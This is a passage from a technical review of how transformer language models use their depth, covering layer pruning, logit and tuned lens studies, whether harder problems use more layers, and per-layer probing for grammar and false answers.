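The boundary near the middle has the best support. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, researchers swapped adjacent layers and examined the output of the feed-forward layer that moved one place down. In part of the lower half of the model, this output was more like that of the layer it had replaced than its own usual output. In the upper half, the moved layer's output vector stayed much the same as before, almost at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. The lower layers therefore seem to adapt to their position, while the upper ones do more specialised work.

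### Removing a quarter or half of the layers

In 2024, two groups asked how many layers they could remove permanently. Both looked for layers that barely change the direction of the hidden state. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a Block Influence score, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right)$$

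They removed the layers with the lowest scores, wherever these were in the stack. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed one block of $n$ consecutive layers instead. They chose the block with the smallest angle between the hidden states before and after it, measured at the last token of each text:

$$d_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

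Both rules favour removing upper layers, partly because the residual stream gets longer with depth. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, its Block Influence score is 0.106 when the stream has length 2, but only 0.005 when the stream has length 10. Men and colleagues show that this difference exists even in an untrained model, where the stream grows with depth while each sublayer's output stays about the same length. Yet the added vector counts equally in both cases in the final sum from which the model computes its logits. A layer that hardly turns the stream therefore gets a low score, but it may still contribute substantially to the prediction.

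The last layer is an exception. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Men and colleagues traced most of this increase to the layer's feed-forward sublayer. Removing only that sublayer raised perplexity to 12.35, compared with 7.65 when only the attention sublayer was removed. They suggest that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the unembedding.

When they removed nine of the 32 layers from Llama 2 7B without retraining, the effect depended heavily on the task:

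| Task | Full model | Nine layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 |

Removing nine layers from a compressed version of the same model raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while its MMLU score stayed at about 43%. Judged by MMLU alone, those layers would seem to do almost nothing. Removing about a quarter of the layers from the larger Llama 2 13B did less damage to its summaries, lowering their score only from 23.5 to 17.6.

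Gromov and colleagues removed layers and then repaired the shortened models by training a small number of added parameters on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the first Qwen models. It then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly with every layer removed, without a sudden jump.

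On other tasks, such as HellaSwag and GSM8K, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the upper layers might be needed for reasoning, or whenever the model writes many tokens before answering. To test the second explanation, they had the model write out its reasoning before each MMLU answer, and accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed. They took this as initial evidence that the upper layers are needed for reasoning. But writing out its reasoning had lowered the full model's MMLU accuracy from about 69% to 43%. Since the written steps weren't helping, damage to them might not have affected the answers much.

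Newer models can also lose some layers with little harm, but the amount of harm depends on how the layers are chosen. For Qwen3-8B, Garcia compared removing layers with similar representations to removing layers that could be swapped with little change in the output. Removing one layer raised perplexity by 9.6% with the first method and 2.5% with the second. Removing three raised it by 24.3% and 10.2%. Choosing layers by the replacement test did several times more harm than choosing them by the swap test in Qwen3-8B, but the choice of test made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B. These are preprint results from a single author, but they suggest that layers that look interchangeable on one test may not on another.

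Some of the redundancy may come from attention heads that attend almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. That position can't attend to anything after it, so its value vector is the same for every text, and a head that attended only to it would add the same output whatever the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such heads are concentrated in the deeper layers and that removing them changed accuracy little.

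### Why upper layers matter for one token and hardly for the next

Pruning tests measure the quality of the final output. Csordás and colleagues looked more closely at what each layer adds and which later computations depend on it, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They compared the length of a layer's contribution with the length of the stream it enters, and measured the cosine similarity between the two:

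$$\frac{\lVert a_\ell + f_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}, \qquad \frac{(a_\ell + f_\ell)\cdot h_{\ell-1}}{\lVert a_\ell + f_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}$$

The relative length stayed fairly steady through the lower half, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

As in the analysis of gated neurons, a positive value means the layer strengthens what it reads, and a negative value means the layer weakens it. The first layer's value was close to zero, so that layer mostly wrote in new directions. The values for the next few layers were mostly positive, those for the rest of the lower half were mostly negative, and around the middle they turned positive again. Block Influence would not show this pattern, because neighbouring hidden states point in almost the same direction throughout the model.

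The positive values in the upper half seem to conflict with the idea that the last layers mainly remove information, but both findings could be true because the measure compares each contribution with the whole stream. A layer could suppress a few unlikely tokens while strengthening the stream's largest components.

The researchers ran prompts with one layer skipped and recorded how much the contribution of every later layer changed. They kept the largest change across positions and prompts so they wouldn't miss layers that are needed only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the lower half strongly affected later layers' contributions. Skipping one in the upper half affected them much less, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping a lower layer did. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction without relying much on each other's results.

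In a second version, the researchers skipped the layer only up to a random position and measured the effects only after that position. In this version, skipping an upper layer barely affected later tokens, as described earlier, except for a few layers at the very top.

The structure of a transformer helps explain the difference. Suppose layer 60 of 80 changes the vector at "Wagner". The change stays in the stream at that position and feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. It can reach later positions only if attention in layers 61 to 80 copies it there, and attention adds little to the stream in those layers. A change at layer 10 could reach later positions through attention in any of the 70 layers above.

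These experiments used fixed text, so they don't measure how changing a word would affect the rest of a generated text. They show only that the upper layers have a weak effect on later tokens through hidden states.

Csordás and colleagues found the same contrast in the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and in the chat version of the 70B model. It was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the lower layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model started to combine them only from around layer 40. The change of behaviour at the midpoint therefore isn't universal, although the late layers of Qwen 3 32B still had less effect on future tokens.

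### Do deeper models do new work?

If the upper layers only make small adjustments, a deeper model might do the same work as a shallow one in more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the linear maps between two Qwen 2.5 models described earlier. For every pair of layers, they trained a map to predict the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden state from the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, and measured the error relative to the length of the larger model's hidden state. If the larger model did new work in its extra layers, the maps should predict those layers badly. The best matches were at about the same relative depth, so the researchers concluded that the larger model is more like a stretched version of the smaller one.

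The test could miss new computations whose results are small relative to the hidden state. If a layer computed the answer to a hard question and stored it in a vector of small magnitude, failing to predict that vector would barely raise the relative error.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that models make poor use of the upper half of their layers. Yet they also found that, among 132 open base models, the deeper ones scored higher on a public leaderboard, even after accounting for the width of the hidden state and of the feed-forward layers. Extra layers may therefore be useful even if they do the same kind of work in smaller steps, although deeper models may also differ in other ways, such as their training data.

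### How scoring changes which layers seem important

MMLU results can make a damaged model look intact because of how researchers usually score the test. They compare the probabilities of the four answers and ignore all other tokens. These invented logits show what that can hide:

| Possible next token | Full model | One layer deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 |
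| D | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The | 4.5 | 5.5 |

"A" scores higher than the other three letters in both columns, so the damaged model still gets the question right. If it had to write out its answer, it would now start with "The" and might never give a usable reply.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and found that the effect on MMLU accuracy depended on how they scored the answers. They scored the same questions in three ways. One method compared the likelihoods of the answer options, another compared the likelihoods of each answer as a continuation of the text, and the third had the model write its answer. With both likelihood methods, accuracy fell mainly when the earliest layers were missing. With written answers, it also fell substantially when middle or deep layers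 were missing.

On other tasks, the largest losses from deleting a single layer were:

| Model | Task | Scoring | Largest loss (percentage points) | Where deletion did most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | HellaSwag | Likelihood | 30 | Early layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Finding a value by its key | Likelihood | 80 | First few layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MathQA (multiple-choice math) | Likelihood | 6 | Early layers, with some loss in the middle |
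| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | Written answer | More than 50 | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 in the study's numbering |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a distilled version | GSM8K | Written answer | 60 or more | Early and middle layers |

Deleting middle or upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed its HellaSwag score, which alone would suggest that only the bottom layers matter. The GSM8K results are very different, but GSM8K also requires several steps of arithmetic. These rows therefore combine the effects of task and scoring, and only the MMLU comparison isolates the effect of scoring.

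Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers, and reasoning on middle and deep ones. The evidence for deep reasoning layers is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drops in GSM8K score came from early and middle layers. In Qwen3-8B, the last layer was among the critical ones, and removing any one of certain attention heads there lowered the score by about 60 points. But the last layer helps determine every token the model writes, so this result doesn't show that it specialises in reasoning. A fairer test would compare the drop on GSM8K with the drop on an equally long written task that needs no reasoning.

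The number of layers removed also matters. Llama 3.1 8B still performed well on HellaSwag when a single layer was removed from its middle or upper part, but Llama 2 7B lost 18 points when nine were removed. Each of those nine layers might have seemed unimportant if removed alone.

### Why a harmless deletion doesn't show that a layer is idle

Two layers can each seem unnecessary because they do overlapping work. Suppose layers A and B each add 3 to the correct token's lead over its closest rival, and the rest of the model contributes −1:

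| Change to the model | A's contribution | B's contribution | Lead of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A deleted | none | 3 | 2 |
| A deleted, B compensates | none | 5 | 4 |
| Both deleted | none | none | −1 |

Deleting either layer alone leaves the top token unchanged, but deleting both changes it. The third row shows self-repair, a form of compensation that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla. In that row, deleting A lowers the lead by only 1, although A had been contributing 3.

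Redundancy could also explain why MMLU accuracy stayed flat and then collapsed in the pruning experiments. Each removal would reduce the overlap between layers until too little remained. But accuracy can also drop abruptly when the right answer's score declines gradually until it falls below a wrong answer's, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that the layers are redundant.

Averages can also make it hard to see what a layer does. If deleting a layer changed the top token at only one position in 50, 98% of predictions would stay the same, but the changed ones might include every name or date in the text.

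A harmful deletion is ambiguous in a different way, because the layers above receive inputs unlike those in training. Gromov and colleagues found good evidence of this when they pruned Llama 2 70B with a simpler rule, removing the deepest layers except the very last one. Without healing, a short round of training on web text, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ quickly fell close to guessing. With healing, the rule did almost as well as choosing layers by angle. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the model all the knowledge it seemed to have lost, so much of the damage must have come from the mismatch between the newly joined layers rather than from the loss of anything stored in the removed ones.

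## Do harder words and harder tasks use more layers?

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, so it can't use more layers on a hard word than on an easy one. But it may settle on easy words such as "of" in earlier layers than on words that depend on recalling a fact. Averages over a large sample of text hide such differences, so researchers have sorted words by type and problems by difficulty, and compared the groups.

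### Common words first, then revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and ran them through GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They recorded the top token after every layer with a tuned lens, which is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. They found a pattern they call "guess-then-refine", in which the top tokens in early layers are common words and later layers replace most of them with words that fit the context.

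To measure this, they ranked each model's tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common make up 23% to 25% of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time after layer 1, but only about a third of the time at the last layer. By then the model had replaced about 80% of the common tokens it had predicted at layer 1. It had also replaced nearly all of its layer 1 predictions from outside the hundred most common tokens, though there were few of these.

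Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how little information the early layers have. After layer 1, the model has had only one round of attention to gather context, and the hidden state has not yet reached the middle feed-forward layers that help supply facts, so a common word is the best guess. Always guessing "the" would be right about 4% to 5% of the time, far more often than always guessing "baseball".

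### Does the model guess, or does the lens?

The tuned lens itself could have produced this pattern. Its training minimises a KL divergence, which gives more weight to common tokens because they have higher probabilities. The plain logit lens shows the opposite, ranking mostly rare tokens first in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues think this happens because the logit lens fails to decode those layers. Most of the vocabulary is rare, so a poor decoder will usually pick a rare token.

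They made two checks. The first compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average probability in the model's final output, and the averages matched. But as explained earlier, a lens that ignored the text could also pass this check.

For the second check, they trained a new lens and cut the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. This made it about as influential as a word ranked between 101st and 1,000th. In Pythia 6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers.

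The extra weight on "the" is therefore unlikely to explain why it comes first so often. But Gupta and colleagues reduced the influence of only one of the ten words. If the unembedding has similar columns for "the" and "a", training that raises the score of one will also raise the score of the other.

The check also can't distinguish between the model guessing and the lens defaulting to common words when it lacks information. Gupta and colleagues argue that a bias in the lens would affect every layer, since all the translators have the same training objective. But this default would produce common words only in the early layers, which is the pattern they observed.

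A better control would be a lens that uses only the added vector $b_\ell$, without the hidden state. If its top token at layer 1 were also one of the ten most common tokens, the lens alone could account for the early guesses. Without such a test, it is safer to conclude that a linear map can extract little about the next word from the early layers.

### Which kinds of word settle first?

Gupta and colleagues then grouped the models' final predictions by part of speech, using 100,000 passages per group. For each prediction, they found the earliest layer at which the lens ranked that token first. For determiners such as "the", this was around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation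 mark.

The early guesses could produce much of this gap. Suppose a lens gave "the" at every layer up to layer 19, whatever the text. Whenever the model's final prediction was "the", the lens would seem to have found it at layer 1, but it couldn't find a noun before layer 20. The researchers also measured the last time a token moved into first place, with similar results, but that measure has the same weakness. A fairer test would compare how often the lens gives "the" in places where the model goes on to predict it and in places where it doesn't.

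The plain logit lens is a partial check because it has no trained preference for common words. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, applied it to 2,500 sentences with the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B and recorded the layer at which the rank of the correct next word stayed exactly the same for five layers in a row. That layer averaged 21.9 for conjunctions, about 25 for determiners and prepositions, about 27 for nouns and verbs, and 27.9 for proper nouns.

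The order is similar to the one Gupta and colleagues found, but the averages may be weak evidence about depth. Rathi assigned the last layer to every word whose rank never settled. A run of five equal ranks has to begin by layer 24. If he counted from the start of the run, an average of 27.9 means that at least 97% of proper nouns never settled. A word in first place can easily stay there for five layers, whereas a word ranked around 5,000th will almost always move a little. The measure therefore tends to give earlier layers to words that the model predicts correctly. Verbs failed to reach first place at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners.

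### Facts that take several tokens

The answer to "The Statue of Liberty is located in" may take three tokens, "New", "York" and "City". Gupta and colleagues traced such answers using questions the models got right. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A one-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 15. The prompts differed by position, with 409 for the first token and 924 for the third, so part of the difference could come from the choice of facts.

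The later tokens are easier partly because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow. After "New York", "City" is a likely continuation even if the model hasn't learned where the statue is. Each chosen token also makes the result of all the layers available to the first layer at the next step. The model may need 27 layers to arrive at "New", but once "New" is in the text, layer 1 can use it to help predict the next token. An early reading for "York" therefore doesn't mean that the model retrieved the fact in 20 layers.

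When the models gave a wrong fact, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. Later tokens still generally emerged at earlier layers than the first. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a wrong fact may take less effort to recall. The comparison depends on where another language model, Gemini 2.5, marked the end of each wrong answer.

### Gathering the options before choosing

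To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to produce one of the permitted answers and pick the right one. Gupta and colleagues tracked the ranks of the permitted answers in four tasks, including MMLU (A to D) and a film-review task ("positive" or "negative"). Each prompt began with four worked examples. The permitted answers usually rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and their order kept changing in the second half. In Pythia 6.9B, "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer.

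They tested this with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They ran the model on a film-review prompt, copied the hidden state at the answer position after some layer, and inserted it at the same layer and position while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the copied state came from a low layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a higher one, even if the question was about a subject like chemistry.

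The switch shows that by a certain depth, the answer position carries the type of answer, and the layers above no longer use the rest of the prompt to correct it. It doesn't show that those layers choose between the options, because the copied state might already have contained the specific answer "positive" for them to pass on. Comparing each patched answer with the right answer for the original review would help to tell which happened.

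The lens predicted the depth of the switch well in three of the four models. The predicted depth was the first layer where the permitted answers held all the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, this prediction was too late because tokens such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter took one of those ranks.

### Do harder problems reach higher layers?

The results above compare easy and hard tokens, but Csordás and colleagues compared easy and hard problems and found no difference in how many layers the model used. A problem with several steps should need more layers if the model solves it in one pass, because each layer can only use results from the layers below it.

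Their main measure, the depth score, uses the skipping experiments from the previous section that counted only effects on later tokens. Averaging the changes in later layers' contributions gives an effect $e_\ell$ for each skipped layer, and the depth score is the average layer index, weighted by these effects:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

For a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2.0. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the score would be 3.0.

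The researchers calculated the score for maths problems from the MATH dataset, which labels each problem with a difficulty level, and for questions that require chaining several facts. They used 20 examples at each level. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score did not rise with the difficulty of the problem or the number of facts. Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

They also tested individual prompts with a method they call residual erasure. It replaces the hidden state of one token after one layer with an average hidden state from that layer, then measures how much the probabilities of the answer change. Repeating this at different layers shows how far up the stack the answer still depends on that token's information. If a model computes 5 + 7 + 6 by adding the first two numbers before the third, its answer should still depend on the 6 at layers where it no longer depends on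 the 5. In the Llama models, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the stack and hardly at all after that. The Qwen 3 models used more layers, but they still did not use higher layers for later steps than for earlier ones.

When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use higher layers in the four examples they examined. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that uses the same parameters at several depths. It was also stronger when training covered only the answers, not the questions. A transformer can therefore learn to use more depth for later steps, but it may not learn to do so from ordinary language training.

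Further training of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had little effect. Its upper layers seemed more important afterward only at the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### Do reasoning models use more depth?

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested whether they also use more layers for each token. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. One of their measures finds the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. The table gives the relative depth of that layer before and after reasoning training, for everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and a high-school maths contest (AIME 2024):

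| Model size | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.82 → 0.07 | 0.86 → 0.89 |
| 7 billion | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
| 32 billion | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.91 |

The values don't rise consistently from left to right or with reasoning training. Hu and colleagues concluded that reasoning models improve by working through longer texts rather than computing more deeply for each token. The value of 0.07 is almost certainly due to a flaw in the measure, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable.

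The choice of measure can matter more than the task. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) applied the same measures to models that plan a series of actions. In one model, layers began to strengthen the stream instead of weakening it at a relative depth of 0.40 to 0.42, while the two logit-lens measures gave depths of 0.92 to 0.98.

Measurements of single tokens show larger differences. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen 3 reasoning model, a version of Llama 70B trained to imitate R1, and GPT-OSS. They counted a token as settled at the first layer where the logit lens came close enough to the final distribution. In a worked example from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" often settled at fairly low layers, while the answer, "13", and tokens after a plus or equals sign settled near the top. As "13" was repeated later in the text, it settled at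 gradually lower layers, as the tokens of a multi-token fact do once the first one is in the text.

Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of tokens in each response that did not settle until roughly the top 15% of layers. Responses with a higher share were more often correct, with an average correlation of 0.687 across 32 combinations of model and test. Each correlation comes from only five points, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups and used the average accuracy of each.

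This isn't evidence that harder problems use more layers, and it may even suggest that they use fewer. If each group mixes responses to different questions, the groups with high accuracy probably contain more of the easy ones. The share may also depend on writing style, since wordy responses contain more function words.

Another result suggests that the share doesn't mainly measure work on the difficult steps. The researchers used the share to choose the more promising half of 48 responses to each AIME 2025 question, then took a majority vote. Accuracy was 94.7% when they calculated the share from only the first 50 tokens of each response, compared with 94.0% when they used the whole response. Responses averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 can't contain much of the solution.

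### Can both findings be right?

Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which a token becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect later computation. A model's prediction could be "the" from layer 5 onward while the layers above still prepare information for later positions. The first measure would then give a low depth and the second a high one.

The depth score also leaves out effects on the token the model is about to produce, where extra depth is most likely to appear because the upper layers mainly affect that token. It counts only effects on later tokens, so it could stay the same even if a hard token needed more work in the upper layers. It would also stay the same if a harder problem doubled the effect of every layer.

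Difficulty also means something different in each case. The solution to a contest problem is mostly ordinary words and symbols, so averaging over all its tokens could hide a few that depend on the highest layers. Gupta and colleagues also tested smaller models, with at most 8 billion parameters, while Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with models of 70 billion.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided several of these problems by using a task with a known number of steps and a one-token answer. Each prompt describes a chain of two to ten family relations, and the model has to name the relation between the first and last people. The study tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, including Phi-4-Reasoning and two small models trained to imitate R1, using both a lens and activation patching.

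With the logit lens, most of the smaller models showed no difference between short and long chains. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains. This supports the idea that harder problems need more depth, but the models were also less accurate on long chains. A weaker signal for the right answer may become the top prediction at a later layer even if the model computes it at the same layers.

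The patching experiment doesn't require the answer to be readable. Suppose Anna's brother is Ben, Ben's brother is Carl and Carl's brother is Dan, which makes Dan Anna's brother. If Carl is Ben's father instead, Dan is her uncle. The researchers ran both versions, then copied one hidden state from the original into the altered one. They measured how far this restored the original answer:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}\right)$$

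Here $D$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, $R$ is 3/6, so the copied state restores half the difference. Copying the state at the changed word stops restoring the difference once other positions have taken up that word's information. After the information reaches the last position, copying the state there starts to restore the difference.

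In longer chains, information generally left the changed word at a lower layer, so the models seem to fit in extra steps by starting earlier rather than finishing later. Information also reached the last position at a lower layer on average, except in stories with more varied relations. Most of these results come from about 30 examples per condition.

Curth and colleagues found clearer differences after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they trained all the parameters, answers to longer chains appeared at higher layers, and the models used many more of their layers to combine the relations. But these models could no longer write ordinary text, and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention sublayers, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains well. These models also used more layers to combine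 relations in longer chains, though the answers became readable at about the same depth for every length. The need to predict all kinds of text may therefore limit how many layers a model can use for one hard problem.

These results suggest that the depth a model uses can vary with difficulty, but that the effect in ordinary pretrained models is modest and easy to miss. A more decisive experiment would pad the short chains with irrelevant sentences so that all prompts had the same length, and use only questions the model answers correctly. It would then replace the result of an intermediate step, such as "Carl is Anna's father", and find the highest layer at which this still changes the answer. If that layer rose with the number of preceding steps, the model would be using extra depth to build one result on another. If the only change were that the answer became readable at a higher layer,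 signal strength could explain the difference.

For a reasoning model, the same test would have to be run at tokens within the solution it writes. Curth and colleagues gave Phi-4-Reasoning the stories without the chat format it was trained on. On ten-step chains, its accuracy reached 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank to be filled in. They think the missing format may be partly responsible.

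## Why probe every layer instead of only the last?

On long family chains, Phi-4-Reasoning's correct answer was often readable at intermediate layers but not at the last one, so someone who read only the last layer would have missed it. Researchers who train probes run the same risk, and their argument for probing every layer has four steps:

1. Layers write different things. Low feed-forward layers respond mostly to particular words, for example, while layers further up add facts about the subject of a sentence.
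2. The last layers mainly serve the next token. Some of their neurons weaken the directions they read, which may remove information that the next token doesn't need.
3. Other information, such as the grammar of a sentence or the truth of an answer, may therefore be easier to read before the last layers.
4. Nobody can yet predict the depth at which a given kind of information is easiest to read, so researchers have to try the layers and compare them.

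The third step concerns how easily a probe can read the information, which may still be present at the last layer. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

To detect false answers, researchers train a separate $w$ and $b$ for each layer on answers they have labelled true or false, and leave the language model unchanged. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random false answer higher than a random true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

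Suppose false answers score 2 points higher than true ones on average, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92. If later layers add unrelated variation that doubles the standard deviation, the AUROC falls to 0.76, even though the averages are still 2 points apart.

### From grammar in BERT to false answers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT on eight language tasks, including labelling parts of speech, finding phrases and grammatical links, working out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and deciding which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). For each task, the probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", a probe labelling "toronto" could use "playoffs" only if attention had already brought information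 about it to the position of "toronto".

They measured depth in two ways. For the first, each probe read a weighted sum of the embedding and all the layers, and learned the weights $s_\ell$ during training. The average layer index under these weights is the centre of gravity:

$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{weights}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$, the expected layer is

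$$\bar{\ell}_{\text{gains}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, if the score is 60 with the embedding alone and rises to 70, 80 and 85 as we add layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains are 10, 10 and 5. The expected layer is then (1×10 + 2×10 + 3×5)/25 = 1.8.

In the 24-layer BERT, both measures gave the same order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles, coreference. But for many tasks the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough to solve the easy examples in early layers. In one dataset, a probe could label 89% of parts of speech correctly from the embeddings alone. So most examples can become solvable far below the layers that the probe weights most heavily.

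For some tasks about meaning, the learned weights were nearly equal across layers. The order also held only on average. In one example, probes on lower layers labelled "toronto" as a city, while probes on higher layers labelled it as an organisation, apparently after the model had identified it as the object of "smoked".

BERT fills in missing words and its positions can attend in both directions, so these depths may not apply to models that generate text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) probed such models for truth instead of grammar. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they wrote true and false statements on various topics, ran a language model on one statement at a time, and trained a small neural network on the hidden state from one layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Azaria and Mitchell tried layers 16, 20, 24,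 28 and the last in a 32-layer model, and that some of the intermediate layers did best.

Those statements came from the researchers, and a model's own mistakes may look different inside the model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues studied answers that models had generated. According to Wang and colleagues, Orgad's team probed every fifth layer from 1 to 31 and found the middle ones more informative. Orgad's team also compared token positions and got the best results at the token that states the answer, such as "Seattle" in a long sentence about the Space Needle. Finding that token requires either a reference answer or a second language model, which limits the method's use on new text.

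Intermediate layers also have an advantage on tasks unrelated to truth. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use one vector to represent a whole text, for example to search or sort documents. Intermediate layers consistently gave stronger features than the last one, both in transformers and in state-space models, another type of network.

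### Does the score reflect the layer or the probe?

All these comparisons assume that a higher score means a layer represents the property better. But a probe with enough parameters and training data can learn a task for itself from any hidden state that identifies the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. For part-of-speech labelling, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

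They used ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era with two recurrent layers:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the layer. The comparison of the two linear probes matters more for choosing a layer, because layer 1 has higher accuracy but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would let the probe learn the word's usual tag without using context.

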